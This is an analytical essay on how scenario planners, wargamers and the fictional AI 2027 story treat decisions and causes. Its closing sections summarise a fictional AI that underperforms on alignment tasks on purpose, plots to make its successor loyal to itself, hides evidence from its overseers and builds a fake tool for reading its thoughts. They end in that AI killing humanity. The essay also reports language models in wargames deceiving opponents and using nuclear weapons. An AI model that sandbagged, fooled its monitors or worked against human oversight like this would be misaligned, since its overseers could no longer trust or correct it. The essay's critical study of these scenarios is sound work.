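1. **Is a settlement negotiated?** If not, the result is "Ostrich". The government forms an alliance with moderates and excludes the liberation movements. Mass resistance brings repression, repression scares off business, and the economy stagnates. The claim is that no government can last without a deal with its main opponents.
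2. **If so, is the transition rapid and decisive?** If not, the result is "Lame Duck". Minority vetoes and clauses that phase out the old system slowly force a coalition into weak compromises. Even an effective coalition would fail, because investors would hold back until they knew who would govern next. The claim is that safeguards meant to create confidence destroy it.
3. **If so, are the new government's policies sustainable?** If not, the result is "Icarus". Huge public spending produces a boom for a year or two, followed by inflation, collapse and probably authoritarian rule. The claim is that the poor would end up worse off than if the government had spent less.

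Answering yes to all three questions leads to "Flight of the Flamingos", in which growth starts slowly and averages almost 5 per cent a year. The incomes of the poor rise by 6 to 9 per cent a year, and those of the rich by 1 to 3 per cent.

The chain gives more information about causes than a matrix does, because it orders the conditions and gives a mechanism for each failure. It also shows who would have to act. A yes to the first question requires the agreement of at least two sides, any of which can refuse. The answer to the third depends mostly on the new government, although the team warned that right-wingers, alienated youth, corrupt officials, trade unions and businesses that withdraw their money could each prevent the Flamingos scenario.

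The team saw that the first two questions were linked. Without some compromises there would be no settlement, but the wrong compromises would produce the Lame Duck, and the team could not say which ones those were. Suppose that generous guarantees for the white minority give a 90 per cent chance of a settlement, but only a 40 per cent chance of a decisive transition once it is reached. With modest guarantees, the figures are 60 and 80 per cent. The chance of achieving both is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 with generous guarantees and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 with modest ones. On these invented figures, modest guarantees are the better policy, even though they make failure to reach a settlement four times as likely. The pivotal decision would then be how much to concede, which isn't one of the three questions.

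"Ostrich" is also less final than its place in the chain suggests. The team thought the parties would probably return to the negotiating table eventually, in worse conditions. A "no" therefore leads partly back to the same question, and the main harm is the damage done in the meantime. The team wrote this story ten days after white voters had overwhelmingly backed reform, when most observers expected an interim government within months. The talks broke down soon afterwards and then resumed, so South Africa in effect answered the first question "no" and then "yes" before holding its first elections open to all races in April 1994.

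In the best ending, "Flight of the Flamingos", South Africa also benefits from a fairly stable region and access to world markets, neither of which follows from prudent budgets. A government with the same budgets and a war next door might have done much worse.

### Whether Mont Fleur changed policy

The team presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups, including the leadership of the ANC and the governing National Party. According to Kahane's introduction, the National Party leader, F. W. de Klerk, was quoted as saying "I am not an Ostrich", and at least one party, which Kahane doesn't name, reconsidered its approach to the constitutional talks. Kahane also says the new government was surprisingly careful with money, after some of the left's most influential economists had helped write "Icarus". Two members of the team, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later ran the finance ministry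 and the central bank.

This is weak evidence that the Mont Fleur scenarios had influence. De Klerk's remark shows that he had heard of them and disliked the label, but he had been negotiating before anyone wrote them. Economists who agreed at Mont Fleur that overspending was dangerous may have changed their minds there, or been invited because they were open to the idea. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, credits "Flight of the Flamingos" with foreseeing the later period of fiscal prudence and growth "with some accuracy", but a forecast can be accurate without having caused anything. Kahane makes a modest and believable claim. He writes that the project did not resolve the crisis, but contributed to a shared vocabulary alongside dozens of other forums in those years. Showing more would require records of a party changing its position after a presentation, for reasons it took from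 the scenarios.

The evidence from Kenya is similar. Mische interviewed more than a dozen people involved in the project there and its successors. They believed it had influenced a national development plan and, after the violence, the push for a new constitution, but many were frustrated that politicians had ignored it for years. Mische also assembled a database of 238 public scenario projects from 1990 to 2017. Very few made policy recommendations, and none produced a clear decision. She doesn't regard this as a failure, because the workshops are meant to generate possibilities that participants take back to organisations that make decisions.

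The message of a set of scenarios can change as people retell it. The 1992 text presents its scenarios as descriptions of what might happen, not as blueprints. Reos Partners, a consultancy that Kahane co-founded, later summarised them as three futures to avoid and one to work towards. That summary is fair, because the team clearly preferred "Flight of the Flamingos", but it turns a description of possible futures into a recommendation. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, argue that such changes are usual. The emphasis of a story about the future can shift once other people engage with it, and no single group controls its meaning.

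### Human choice without a chooser

The Global Scenario Group, an international team of development researchers, placed choice at the centre of its work. Gallopin, Hammond and colleagues (1997), in *Branch Points*, wrote for the group that the world had reached "an uncertain branch point" from which very different futures could unfold in the twenty-first century. They described three kinds of future, with two versions of each:

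- In "Conventional Worlds", today's values and institutions continue, either with markets left to solve social and environmental problems or with strong government reform.
- In "Barbarization", problems overwhelm both markets and reform. Civilisation breaks down, or elites retreat into protected enclaves and rule over an impoverished majority.
- In "Great Transitions", values themselves change, and people either turn to small local economies or build a fairer and less wasteful industrial civilisation.

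Gallopin and colleagues openly base their work on a "conviction" that informed human choice can shape the future in essential ways, through government policies, civic initiatives and individual decisions. But they don't name anyone who makes these choices, and their branch points are spread over decades. The closest thing to a decision is the difference between the two Conventional Worlds. In the reform version "the political will evolves", which describes a change in what governments want without saying who or what causes it.

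The right choice also does not guarantee the right ending, since reform can still prove too weak to prevent Barbarization. Gallopin and colleagues recommend reform in the near term because it lowers the risk of disaster and keeps a Great Transition possible. Their claim is more careful than the usual one in a forked story. They value reform for the later decisions it leaves open, so they can be right even if reform alone would not be enough.

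The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study of the world's ecosystems, was more explicit about whether its paths stay apart. Its four scenarios do not converge, because ecosystems respond slowly and some damage can't be undone, but decisions within one scenario could still turn it into something like another. Few writers of branching scenarios explain both points.

### What planners mean by "cause"

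Most of the causal reasoning in the workshop is in the arrows participants draw in step three. Cairns and Wright (2018), in *Advanced Methods in Scenario Development*, admit that "cause" is "left undefined" in practice and that participants draw the arrows loosely. An arrow from "unemployment" to "unrest" might mean that unemployment makes unrest certain, that it makes unrest slightly more likely, or only that the two tend to occur together. The effect of unemployment on the probability of unrest is close to 1 under the first meaning but could be zero under the last. Metz and Sadler-Smith (2026), in *Bringing Back Intuition into Scenario Planning*, found that "intuition", the other half of the method's name, also remains poorly defined.

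In *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, Derbyshire and Wright (2017) argue that planners look mainly for efficient causes, the events and actions that set off other events. Efficient causes are one of the four kinds that Aristotle distinguished to explain why something exists or happens. For a house, the efficient cause is the builder, the material cause is the bricks and timber, the formal cause is the plan, and the final cause is the purpose, to provide shelter. Derbyshire and Wright propose a step-by-step version of the Intuitive Logics method that covers the other kinds too, and they draw lessons from it for how to question experts.

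In the Mont Fleur scenarios, the efficient cause of a settlement is that the parties sign. The material causes might include a stagnating economy that neither side can sustain, and the formal cause might be the rules of the negotiations, including who has a veto. The final cause is what the parties want, and the team stated its assumption that they were negotiating partly because they understood the danger of irreversible decline. A workshop that records only the signature will make the settlement look like a free choice at one moment. If the other causes are strong enough, a failure to sign in one year may only delay the settlement.

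MacKay and Stoyanova (2016), in *Scenario planning with a sociological eye*, use sociology and the example of Scotland's 2014 independence referendum to argue that futures emerge from the interaction between actors and the structures that restrict some actions and make others possible. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, recommend that planners study more history so that they can base their causal reasoning about the future on how change has happened before.

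The criticism is justified, and the additions would help planners notice when a decision is less open, or its effect less lasting, than a story suggests, but they would not show how large the effect is. A team could list all four kinds of cause for a settlement and still not know whether signing raises the chance of lasting peace by 5 or 50 percentage points.

Wack's approach also makes it harder to isolate one decision. According to a summary of his papers by Futurescreening (2015), he held that changing a single variable is not scenario planning, because in the real world no variable moves alone. A planner who follows this advice will deliberately write endings that differ in many ways. But expensive oil causes people to drive less, whereas a bad harvest in the same year is an unrelated change. Wack was right that changing one number in a spreadsheet is not enough, but his point does not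 justify adding unrelated differences between endings.

### The reply that scenarios are not predictions

Many planners would answer that their critics misunderstand the purpose of their work. After the disappointing response in 1972, Wack's team stopped trying to produce a document that would look accurate in hindsight and tried to change how managers saw the world. He argued that even the best analysis would run off managers like "water on a stone" if they kept their old view. EU-LISTCO's *Scenarios for Governance Breakdown and Violent Conflict in the EU's Neighbourhood* (2019) goes further. It calls scenarios thought experiments and argues that useful ones are not likely to come true, because they have to depart from what people expect.

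This is a good answer to the complaint that a scenario did not come true. It also suggests testing instead whether scenarios change what people think and do. Experiments have to settle whether they change what people think. As for what people do, the business magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that create scenarios find it hard to base real decisions on them.

The reply doesn't remove the causal claims, however. Cairns and Wright say their method is meant to predict what happens within each scenario, based on the causal logic of how that future unfolds. Planners therefore make predictions about each scenario even though they decline to predict which one will occur. "If the new government overspends, the economy will collapse within a few years" is a conditional forecast, and it can be wrong even if no government overspends.

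A change of mind is also useful only if the new belief is better than the old one. Wack thought managers have good judgement when their mental map matches the fundamentals of the real world. At Shell, he attacked the belief that demand for oil would keep growing smoothly and that the company could keep adding refineries and tankers to meet it. His scenarios were valuable because that belief was false. If it had been true, equally vivid scenarios of disruption would have persuaded Shell to hold back investment it needed.

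## How do military planners and wargamers find the choices that matter?

Unlike Shell's scenarios, which left out the company's own decisions, a military plan is largely about the commander's decisions. Officers therefore try to work out in advance which decisions will come up, what they will need to know to make them, and how long they can wait. They then test the plan against an opponent, often in a wargame, where people play the opposing sides and rules or umpires determine what happens.

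### Branches, sequels and decision points

American officers take their vocabulary from *Joint Planning*, the manual for operations that involve more than one service. In its 2020 edition, a branch is an option that planners build into a plan in case events turn out differently, for instance because the enemy does something unexpected. A sequel is the operation that comes after the current one, and planners prepare several because the current one could end in several ways. A decision point is a time and place at which the commander expects to make a key decision. (Officers on a 2026 course study a newer edition, dated July 2025, according to Air University's *AY26 JC5520 Syllabus*.)

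Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper from the US military's joint training staff, gives examples of branch and sequel decisions. Branch decisions include moving the main effort elsewhere or redistributing forces, while sequel decisions include withdrawing or handing the lead to civilian authorities. Staff officers list such decisions in a table that links each one to the information the commander needs. That information covers the enemy, the surroundings and the commander's own forces.

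Suppose a commander has to defend an east bridge and a west bridge with one battalion in reserve. An enemy column is approaching a crossroads from which it can reach either bridge in ten hours. The reserve needs one hour to receive its orders and six hours to drive to either bridge. The decision point might look like this:

- **Decision:** send the reserve to the east bridge or the west bridge.
- **Enemy:** which road does most of the column take at the crossroads?
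- **Own forces:** does the reserve have enough fuel to get there?
- **Deadline:** three hours after the column passes the crossroads (10 − 6 − 1).

The deadline reveals problems that could go unnoticed in a story. If scouts need four hours to confirm which road the column took, their report will arrive an hour late. The commander then has to move the scouts, move the reserve closer or guess.

Most branching scenarios give readers much less information about the decision at the branch point. In the river town story, the council votes on a flood wall one evening, but a reader can't tell what the members were waiting to learn or how much longer they could have waited. The choice about the bridges is open until the third hour, after which the reserve can't arrive in time, and readers can check that deadline against the driving times.

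Planners can identify a decision point without knowing how much the decision affects the outcome. If sending the reserve to the right bridge raises the chance of holding it from 0.50 to 0.55, the commander's decision is clearly defined but hardly matters.

The method also works less well at higher levels of command. Joint Staff J7 warns that planning at senior headquarters may not produce precise decision points, because the environment is too complex to predict each decision. Senior commanders rely more on broad assessments of whether a campaign is working, and on conversations with allies and civilian agencies. A president's decision about a war, or a company's decision about a new technology, is more like these senior commanders' decisions than like the bridges example. A writer who places such a decision at one meeting on one day claims more precision than military planners expect to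 have.

NDU Press (2024), the US National Defense University's press, published a criticism that joint doctrine pays little attention to how information about a commander's own forces connects to decision points. That information would show planners, for example, that the reserve has no fuel. A branching scenario has the same gap if it describes a danger in detail but leaves out whether the person at the branch point has the means to carry out both options.

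### How a wargame produces a path

A staff can test a plan by talking it through in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. One officer says what the force will do, another says how the enemy would react, and the first responds. In larger games, each side has its own team, and umpires adjudicate between them.

Three groups shape the resulting path. The players settle the choice nodes by choosing their moves. The umpires settle the chance nodes by deciding what those moves achieve, using judgement, tables, dice or a computer. The sponsor, who pays for the game and wants something from it, decides where the story starts and may script events along the way, such as a coup on the third day.

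Causal assumptions enter a wargame first through the umpires' rules. Suppose an invading fleet has 20 transport ships, the defenders fire two missiles at each, and a landing needs at least eight ships. If each missile has a 30 per cent chance of sinking its target, a ship survives with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and about ten ships get through. If the chance is 60 per cent, a ship survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and about three get through. Even if both sides play the same way in each case, the sinking probability in the umpires' table will usually determine whether the landing succeeds.

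Starting conditions matter in the same way. A defender with two weeks' warning faces different choices from one attacked by surprise. Rules that forbid moves are harder to notice, because the game's record doesn't show what players would have done if allowed.

The best-known case of a forbidden move is Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes how Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships in an opening attack. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what Van Riper's side could do from then on, because thousands of people had gathered to try out equipment and procedures, and ending the exercise on the first day would have wasted most of that effort. The American side went on to win, but this was no evidence that its plan worked,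 since the organisers had removed the path on which it failed.

Even a game without interference follows only one path. If ten events could each go two ways, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. Players may remember a certain move as the turning point, but they never see what would have followed a different one. Most wargames are never rerun from the same starting position, so a report on a single game is close to a branching scenario with only one of its endings.

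### The Taiwan game

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, did repeat its game. In Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, China tries to land an army on Taiwan in 2026, and teams play out the fighting under written rules. The authors based these rules partly on past campaigns and partly on calculations of how weapons should perform. They ran the game 24 times:

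| Case | Runs | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | What the designers thought most likely | The invasion fails, usually quickly |
| Pessimistic | 18 | Less favourable to Taiwan | Longer and bloodier, but usually no Chinese victory |
| Optimistic | 2 | More favourable to Taiwan | The invasion fails quickly |
| Taiwan stands alone | 1 | No help from the United States or its allies | China wins |

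According to The Debrief's *A Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Becomes Less Likely After Recent War Games*, the run in which Taiwan stood alone was the only one with a clear Chinese victory. The game doesn't show that an invasion has become less likely, as the headline claims, because the designers had one start in every run. They forecast only what would happen if China invaded, although Chinese leaders who believed the results might become more cautious.

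Cancian and colleagues concluded that a successful defence depends on four conditions:

1. Taiwan's own army has to hold the line against the troops that land.
2. The United States has to join the fighting directly and without delay. It could send weapons to Ukraine during a war, but China could cut Taiwan off, so the island would have to fight with what it already had.
3. American forces have to be able to fight from bases in Japan.
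4. The United States has to be able to hit the Chinese fleet quickly and in large numbers from beyond the reach of China's defences, which calls for long-range anti-ship missiles.

Calling a condition necessary is a strong causal claim. It means the defence should usually succeed when the condition holds and almost always fail when only that condition is removed. The designers' method suits this claim because they set a base value for each important assumption, such as whether a certain missile can hit ships or what Japan will allow, and then ran games with different values. Changing one assumption and replaying the game is a practical version of imposing a choice in a probability tree.

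The second condition has the clearest support. The invasion fails in the base case, where the United States fights, and succeeds when nobody helps Taiwan. But the base case was run only three times, and the case without help only once. Even if the defence succeeded in all three base runs, its true chance of success under those rules could be as low as 37 per cent. At that rate, three successes in a row would still happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), and statisticians conventionally doubt an explanation only when it makes the result rarer than that. Changing several assumptions in the same run shows whether the defence survives a bad combination, but not which change hurt it.

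The mechanism is a better reason to believe the finding than the 24 runs are. An army that has landed on an island needs ships to bring food, fuel and ammunition. If the defenders sink the ships, the army runs out of supplies, but if nobody can reach the ships, it keeps growing. The runs are useful for checking that players on the Chinese side, who were trying to win, could not find an easy way around this problem.

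The game's designers decided before each run whether the United States would intervene, so the players never made one of the game's most important decisions. Heginbotham (2023), in *Why We Believe the U.S. Still Has the Upper Hand in War*, writes that China would lose as long as the United States keeps investing in deterrence and "chooses to intervene directly and vigorously". The game is evidence that American intervention would have a large effect, but it can't show whether a president would have that option or how likely a president would be to take it.

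Other conditions depend on decisions made years earlier. The United States can't fire missiles it hasn't bought, and it can't count on Japanese bases without agreements and preparations. A writer who turned this game into a branching scenario would probably put the fork in the White House on the night of the invasion. The president's choice would matter a great deal, but a legislator's vote against the missiles in an earlier budget might already have removed much of its effect.

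The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Intervening greatly raises the chance that Taiwan stays autonomous, but it may lower the chance that the United States is still as powerful ten years later. CSIS reports that the United States and its allies usually kept Taiwan autonomous but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, and that these losses damaged America's position in the world for many years. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* (2023) gives base-case losses of 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops.

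The designers also left nuclear weapons out, which removed some of the worst paths, so "the invasion fails" means that it fails if the war stays conventional. The same three authors later ran a separate game about nuclear use 15 times.

### Wargames as experiments

Cancian and colleagues mainly changed the conditions players faced to see who would win, while other researchers change what players know or own to see what they will decide. In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues argue for games that many people can play under controlled conditions, so that researchers can compare results statistically. In *Wargaming for International Relations research* (2022), Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider explain how to choose players, limit bias and judge whether a result will hold outside the game. They think wargames are most useful for studying rare events and decisions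 that outsiders can't observe.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no records of how a modern nuclear exchange would unfold. Researchers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, took part in the Project on Nuclear Gaming, which studied how different weapons might affect deterrence and stability, according to Sandia National Labs' *Experimental Wargaming*. Reddie and Goldblum's *Evidence of the unthinkable* uses the same approach to study nuclear weapons with special effects, such as a low explosive yield. Strategists have argued for decades about whether such weapons make war less likely, by making threats more believable, or more likely, by making nuclear use seem tolerable.

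The largest of these experiments concerned computer attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that players in such games usually work in groups of four to six, take roles such as head of state or finance minister, and talk as a national security council would. The nuclear game had four versions of the same kind of crisis, in which a team had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear controls, a weakness in its own, both, or neither.

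Schneider and colleagues wanted to compare three possibilities. Teams unsure of their own weapons might strike first, before the weapons stopped working, or they might show restraint. Teams confident in a cyberweapon might be tempted to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. The researchers found that fear of being hacked gave teams no immediate reason to strike first. The researchers were more worried about overconfidence, because teams with a cyberweapon were drawn to more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's forces. Teams that knew of a weakness sometimes responded by delegating the power to launch or considering automation, which carries risks of its own.

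This experiment provides evidence for branching scenarios about why actors choose as they do. A story in which a hacked country panics and launches its missiles would need a special reason for the panic, since most teams in that position didn't react that way. The experiment doesn't measure what happens after a launch, so it provides little evidence about how the decision to launch affects the outcome.

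The small number of teams also limits what can be concluded. Players decide as a team, so 580 players give only about 97 to 145 independent results. If teams of five were split evenly between the four versions, each version would have 29 teams. If about half the teams take some action, the gap between two versions has to be larger than about 26 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Rare decisions are even harder to assess. If none of 29 teams launched a nuclear weapon, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

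The researchers call their work "quasi-experimental", which is another reason for caution. In a full experiment, researchers assign players to versions at random, so the groups should be alike on average. In a quasi-experiment, they have less control, and the players in one version may differ from those in another in experience or nationality. Even so, Schneider and colleagues can compare teams that faced nearly the same crisis, which nobody can do with real crises.

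### Tabletop exercises about AI

Games about AI tend to rely more on discussion than the Taiwan game does. In a tabletop exercise, people play the actors in a scenario and discuss their moves, and a facilitator decides what happens next. AI 2027 drew on about 25 such exercises, in which players took roles such as company leaders, governments and AI systems.

AI 2027 reports how many exercises were run but not how often the players slowed down. That count would help readers judge whether the committee could realistically have chosen either option. If experienced players raced in 24 of 25 games, a six-to-four vote to slow down would look much less likely than it does in the story.

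But it wouldn't show what slowing down achieves. Like the laboratory in the earlier worked example, players are more likely to slow down when the problem is easier to fix, for instance after the facilitator has revealed clear evidence that the AI is deceiving people, so comparing how the slow and fast games ended would tend to exaggerate the effect of slowing down. To avoid this, a facilitator could stop every game at the same moment, toss a coin to decide whether the company slows down, and let the players continue from there.

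*Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about competition to build advanced AI, has a longer published record. Teams play governments and companies that develop AI while trying to manage one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. In those games, races repeatedly made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. Weak cybersecurity or a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

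These patterns count against treating the signing of an agreement as the pivotal decision. If agreements often form and then come under strain, the later decisions to verify, enforce or abandon them may matter as much as the decision to sign. A two-ending story about whether a treaty gets signed would include those later decisions only as part of an ending, so the reader would see each one made only one way.

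The number 43 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The facilitators described what they had noticed across games with different players, and their own rulings helped produce it. A facilitator who believes races are dangerous may sincerely rule that a rushed project goes wrong. The observation that players struggle to keep agreements is probably more trustworthy, because it depends more on what the players did and less on how the facilitator thinks AI works.

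The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental games on AI and nuclear decisions in which people and machines work together under time pressure. It mentions one recent example, the Institute for Security and Technology's structured tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command systems, which was not specifically experimental.

### Language models as players

Experts are expensive and have little free time. A language model can play the same crisis a thousand times overnight, and the researcher can change one sentence in the instructions between runs. That removes much of the difficulty with single paths and small samples, if the model behaves like the people it stands in for.

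In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same teams in simulation. The models' choices broadly agreed with the humans' but differed significantly in individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model the researchers used and whether it chose for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players.

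The written discussions were a poor substitute for a real meeting because the simulated players agreed with each other far too readily. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference, though human teams of pacifists and sociopaths would surely behave differently. A thousand runs would therefore measure very precisely how these models respond, but people could still respond differently.

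The models in that study are now old, but newer ones are not obviously better stand-ins. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models planned ahead, reasoned about their opponents and tried to deceive them. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to give in. Payne did not have humans play the same games, so the results can't show how far the models differ from people, but human players have usually been much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

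Payne also varied whether a game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated far more readily as a known deadline approached. A scenario writer who adds a deadline at the branch point to make the scene more exciting may likewise be changing the decision.

If governments start taking advice from language models in a crisis, these games will become direct evidence about one of the participants. Until then, they are more useful for finding problems in a game's rules, or moves its designers overlooked, than for estimating what a president would do.

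### The objection that a game returns what its designers put in

A sceptic can say that wargames only reproduce their makers' beliefs. If the designers think anti-ship missiles work well, missiles will save Taiwan in the game, and if the facilitator thinks AI races end badly, the race in the game will end badly. Players also bias the results. People who volunteer for a game about AI disasters have probably thought about them more than the average minister has, and people playing for an afternoon don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

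The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games during the Cold War, pointed out that even careful and imaginative people can't list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can supply some of those things. Van Riper's attack surprised the organisers of Millennium Challenge because he was trying to beat them. A writer working alone has no opponent and tends to give the other side moves that suit the plot.

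Schelling's argument supports using games to discover options, but not to measure how often an option succeeds, because the umpire's rules still determine that. A surprising move can prove that a plan is flawed, but if a rule is mistaken, 24 runs will produce the same wrong answer and make it seem more certain.

Designers can reduce this problem by publishing their rules and varying the ones that people dispute. Someone who thinks Cancian and colleagues overrated the missiles can lower the hit rate and play the game again. If the invasion still fails, that conclusion doesn't depend on the disagreement about missiles. If it now succeeds, both sides know which number to investigate. In a tabletop exercise where the facilitator decides outcomes by judgement, a critic first has to get the facilitator to state the rule.

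## What does the choice of endings in AI 2027 claim?

In the two endings of *AI 2027*, the writers choose the actions, as players would, and decide the outcomes, as a facilitator would. Less than three years after the committee votes in October 2027, humanity is either extinct or settling the solar system.

### The vote in October 2027

By September 2027 in the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. It runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Its goals are to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

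An older system, Agent-3, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to their internal activity, as though they had been putting part of their effort into doing the work badly. Probes that roughly read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. None of this is proof, because the probes often raise false alarms. The safety team writes a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*.

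After a public outcry, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4 while work continues at almost full speed.

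The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members switching sides would change the result. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but the pressure and the warning signs come before the branch point, so both endings share them. Nothing in the shared storyline explains why the two members vote differently, which is what a reader should expect if the choice was open.

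The options are also more alike than the words "race" and "slowdown" suggest. The race ending roughly follows the chief executive's compromise. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 but keeps it running at first. The company doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately in either ending, although the researchers asked the committee to stop using it.

### What the team claims for its endings

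Kokotajlo's team scrapped and restarted the story many times before finishing the race ending. They then added the slowdown ending, their best guess at how people could stay in control. They also explored many other branches.

*AI 2027* does not recommend either of its endings as a whole. Its team prefers slowing down to racing but doesn't endorse many of the other choices in the two endings. In an appendix, they describe the slowdown ending as muddling through, with luck, rude awakenings, intense technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles, and they acknowledge that it makes optimistic technical assumptions.

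So the team claims that a vote to slow down is better than a vote to race, but not that it will probably succeed.

### After a vote to race

In November 2027 Agent-4 produces Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. Two more decisions follow within weeks. The committee gives Agent-5 more freedom to act. When China's leader, frightened by evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, the President agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that America should not stop while it is winning.

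The narrator says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had "any plausible chance" of controlling their future. So by the team's own account, the October vote didn't settle the outcome, and a different answer to China in November might still have changed it.

The story does give a reason why a bad vote would be hard to correct. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure it never appears. It even builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which works in every test but always reports that Agent-5 is harmless. If an AI system can do this, the effect of the vote will last because the AI is working to preserve it. Nothing works to preserve the result of a flood wall vote in this way, so a town that regrets its decision can vote again.

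Agent-5 then spreads through the government, the economy and the armed forces. In 2029 America and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the misaligned systems that designed it. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones kill the survivors.

### After a vote to slow down

The slowdown ending has more steps, and many of them need someone to make a further decision:

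1. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share. The copies now have to write to one another in English, which weaker AIs can read.
2. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise in alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals.
3. The researchers use the copies' lies to train a lie detector. They also question older, frozen copies separately, and the copies contradict one another. It emerges that Agent-4 has been hiding research that it meant to use to make its successor loyal to itself, and OpenBrain shuts it down.
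4. The researchers build Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. It is still misaligned, but people can see what it is plotting. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.
5. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to take over the AI projects of five rival American companies. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power for AI rises from 20 to 50 per cent.
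6. By January 2028 a new training method has produced Safer-2, which has the intended goals.
7. America and China discuss a treaty, fail to agree and start racing again. In July their AIs negotiate a settlement, and the war that China had considered never comes.

Most of these steps combine an effect of the vote with something else:

| Step | What the vote contributes | Further decisions | Good luck |
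|---|---|---|---|
| Locked memory | The lock is part of slowing down | Few | Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity, doesn't fight back |
| Outside researchers | A reason to ask for help | The company lets them in | They arrive in time to be useful |
| Lie detector | New lies, told in readable English | The company's leaders accept the evidence | The detector works, and people can understand what Agent-4 was hiding |
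| Readable reasoning | Time to build a weaker system | The company gives up speed | The written reasoning is honest |
| Merged computing power | A lost lead to make up for | The President acts and the rivals' leaders cooperate | The cooperation holds |
| Aligned successor | Time to experiment | The researchers choose what to try | The method works within three months |
| Dealings with China | A smaller lead, and so more tension | Both governments race again | There is no war, and the Chinese AI prefers to bargain |

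Only the locked memory follows almost directly from the vote. The outside researchers and the merger result mainly from further decisions, and the President could have ordered the merger without any slowdown. The aligned successor depends mostly on a fact about the technology that nobody in the story knows in October. In a probability tree, it would follow a chance node, and the committee can only allow more time to look for a method that works.

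The slowdown delays progress by only about three months, since Safer-2 roughly matches in January what Agent-4 could do in October. In February the President chooses a strategy summed up in the story as "We win, they lose". In April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in every field. Some researchers beg for more time but don't get it.

After that, the two endings have much in common. In both, America and China build robots in special economic zones, people lose their jobs but are happy about it, and the two countries' AIs make their own deal behind a public treaty. Both treaties lead to an AI called Consensus-1. The decisive difference is whether the American AI is loyal to the people overseeing it.

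Because the two endings nearly reconverge, AI 2027 implies that the vote matters almost entirely by changing the chance that OpenBrain has an aligned AI by April 2028, apart from any effect on the risk of war. If the American superintelligence had been misaligned without anyone noticing, the slowdown ending could have gone through similar public events and led to the same deaths as the race ending. The researchers in the story know that they would discover the misalignment too late.

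"Humans remain in control" also covers more than one outcome. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes two ways the slowdown ending could continue, both of which the team considers plausible. The committee might hand its power to Congress and eventually to the public, or it might use its control of the AI to end democracy, probably for good. Someone who cares mainly about survival would count either as a success, but someone who cares about democracy would have to work out how the vote affects whether democracy survives.

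### What would be enough without the vote?

Suppose the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, but one of the later steps happens anyway. Adding researchers would probably not be enough, because in the race ending the safety team is already suspicious and nobody acts on its urgent memos. Merging the companies' computing power could make things worse by giving Agent-4 more to use, although it would also lengthen the lead and so weaken the main argument against slowing down.

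A working lie detector might be enough if it came before Agent-5. Its results would give the committee better evidence and a reason to vote again. A few weeks later, Agent-5 could probably defeat it.

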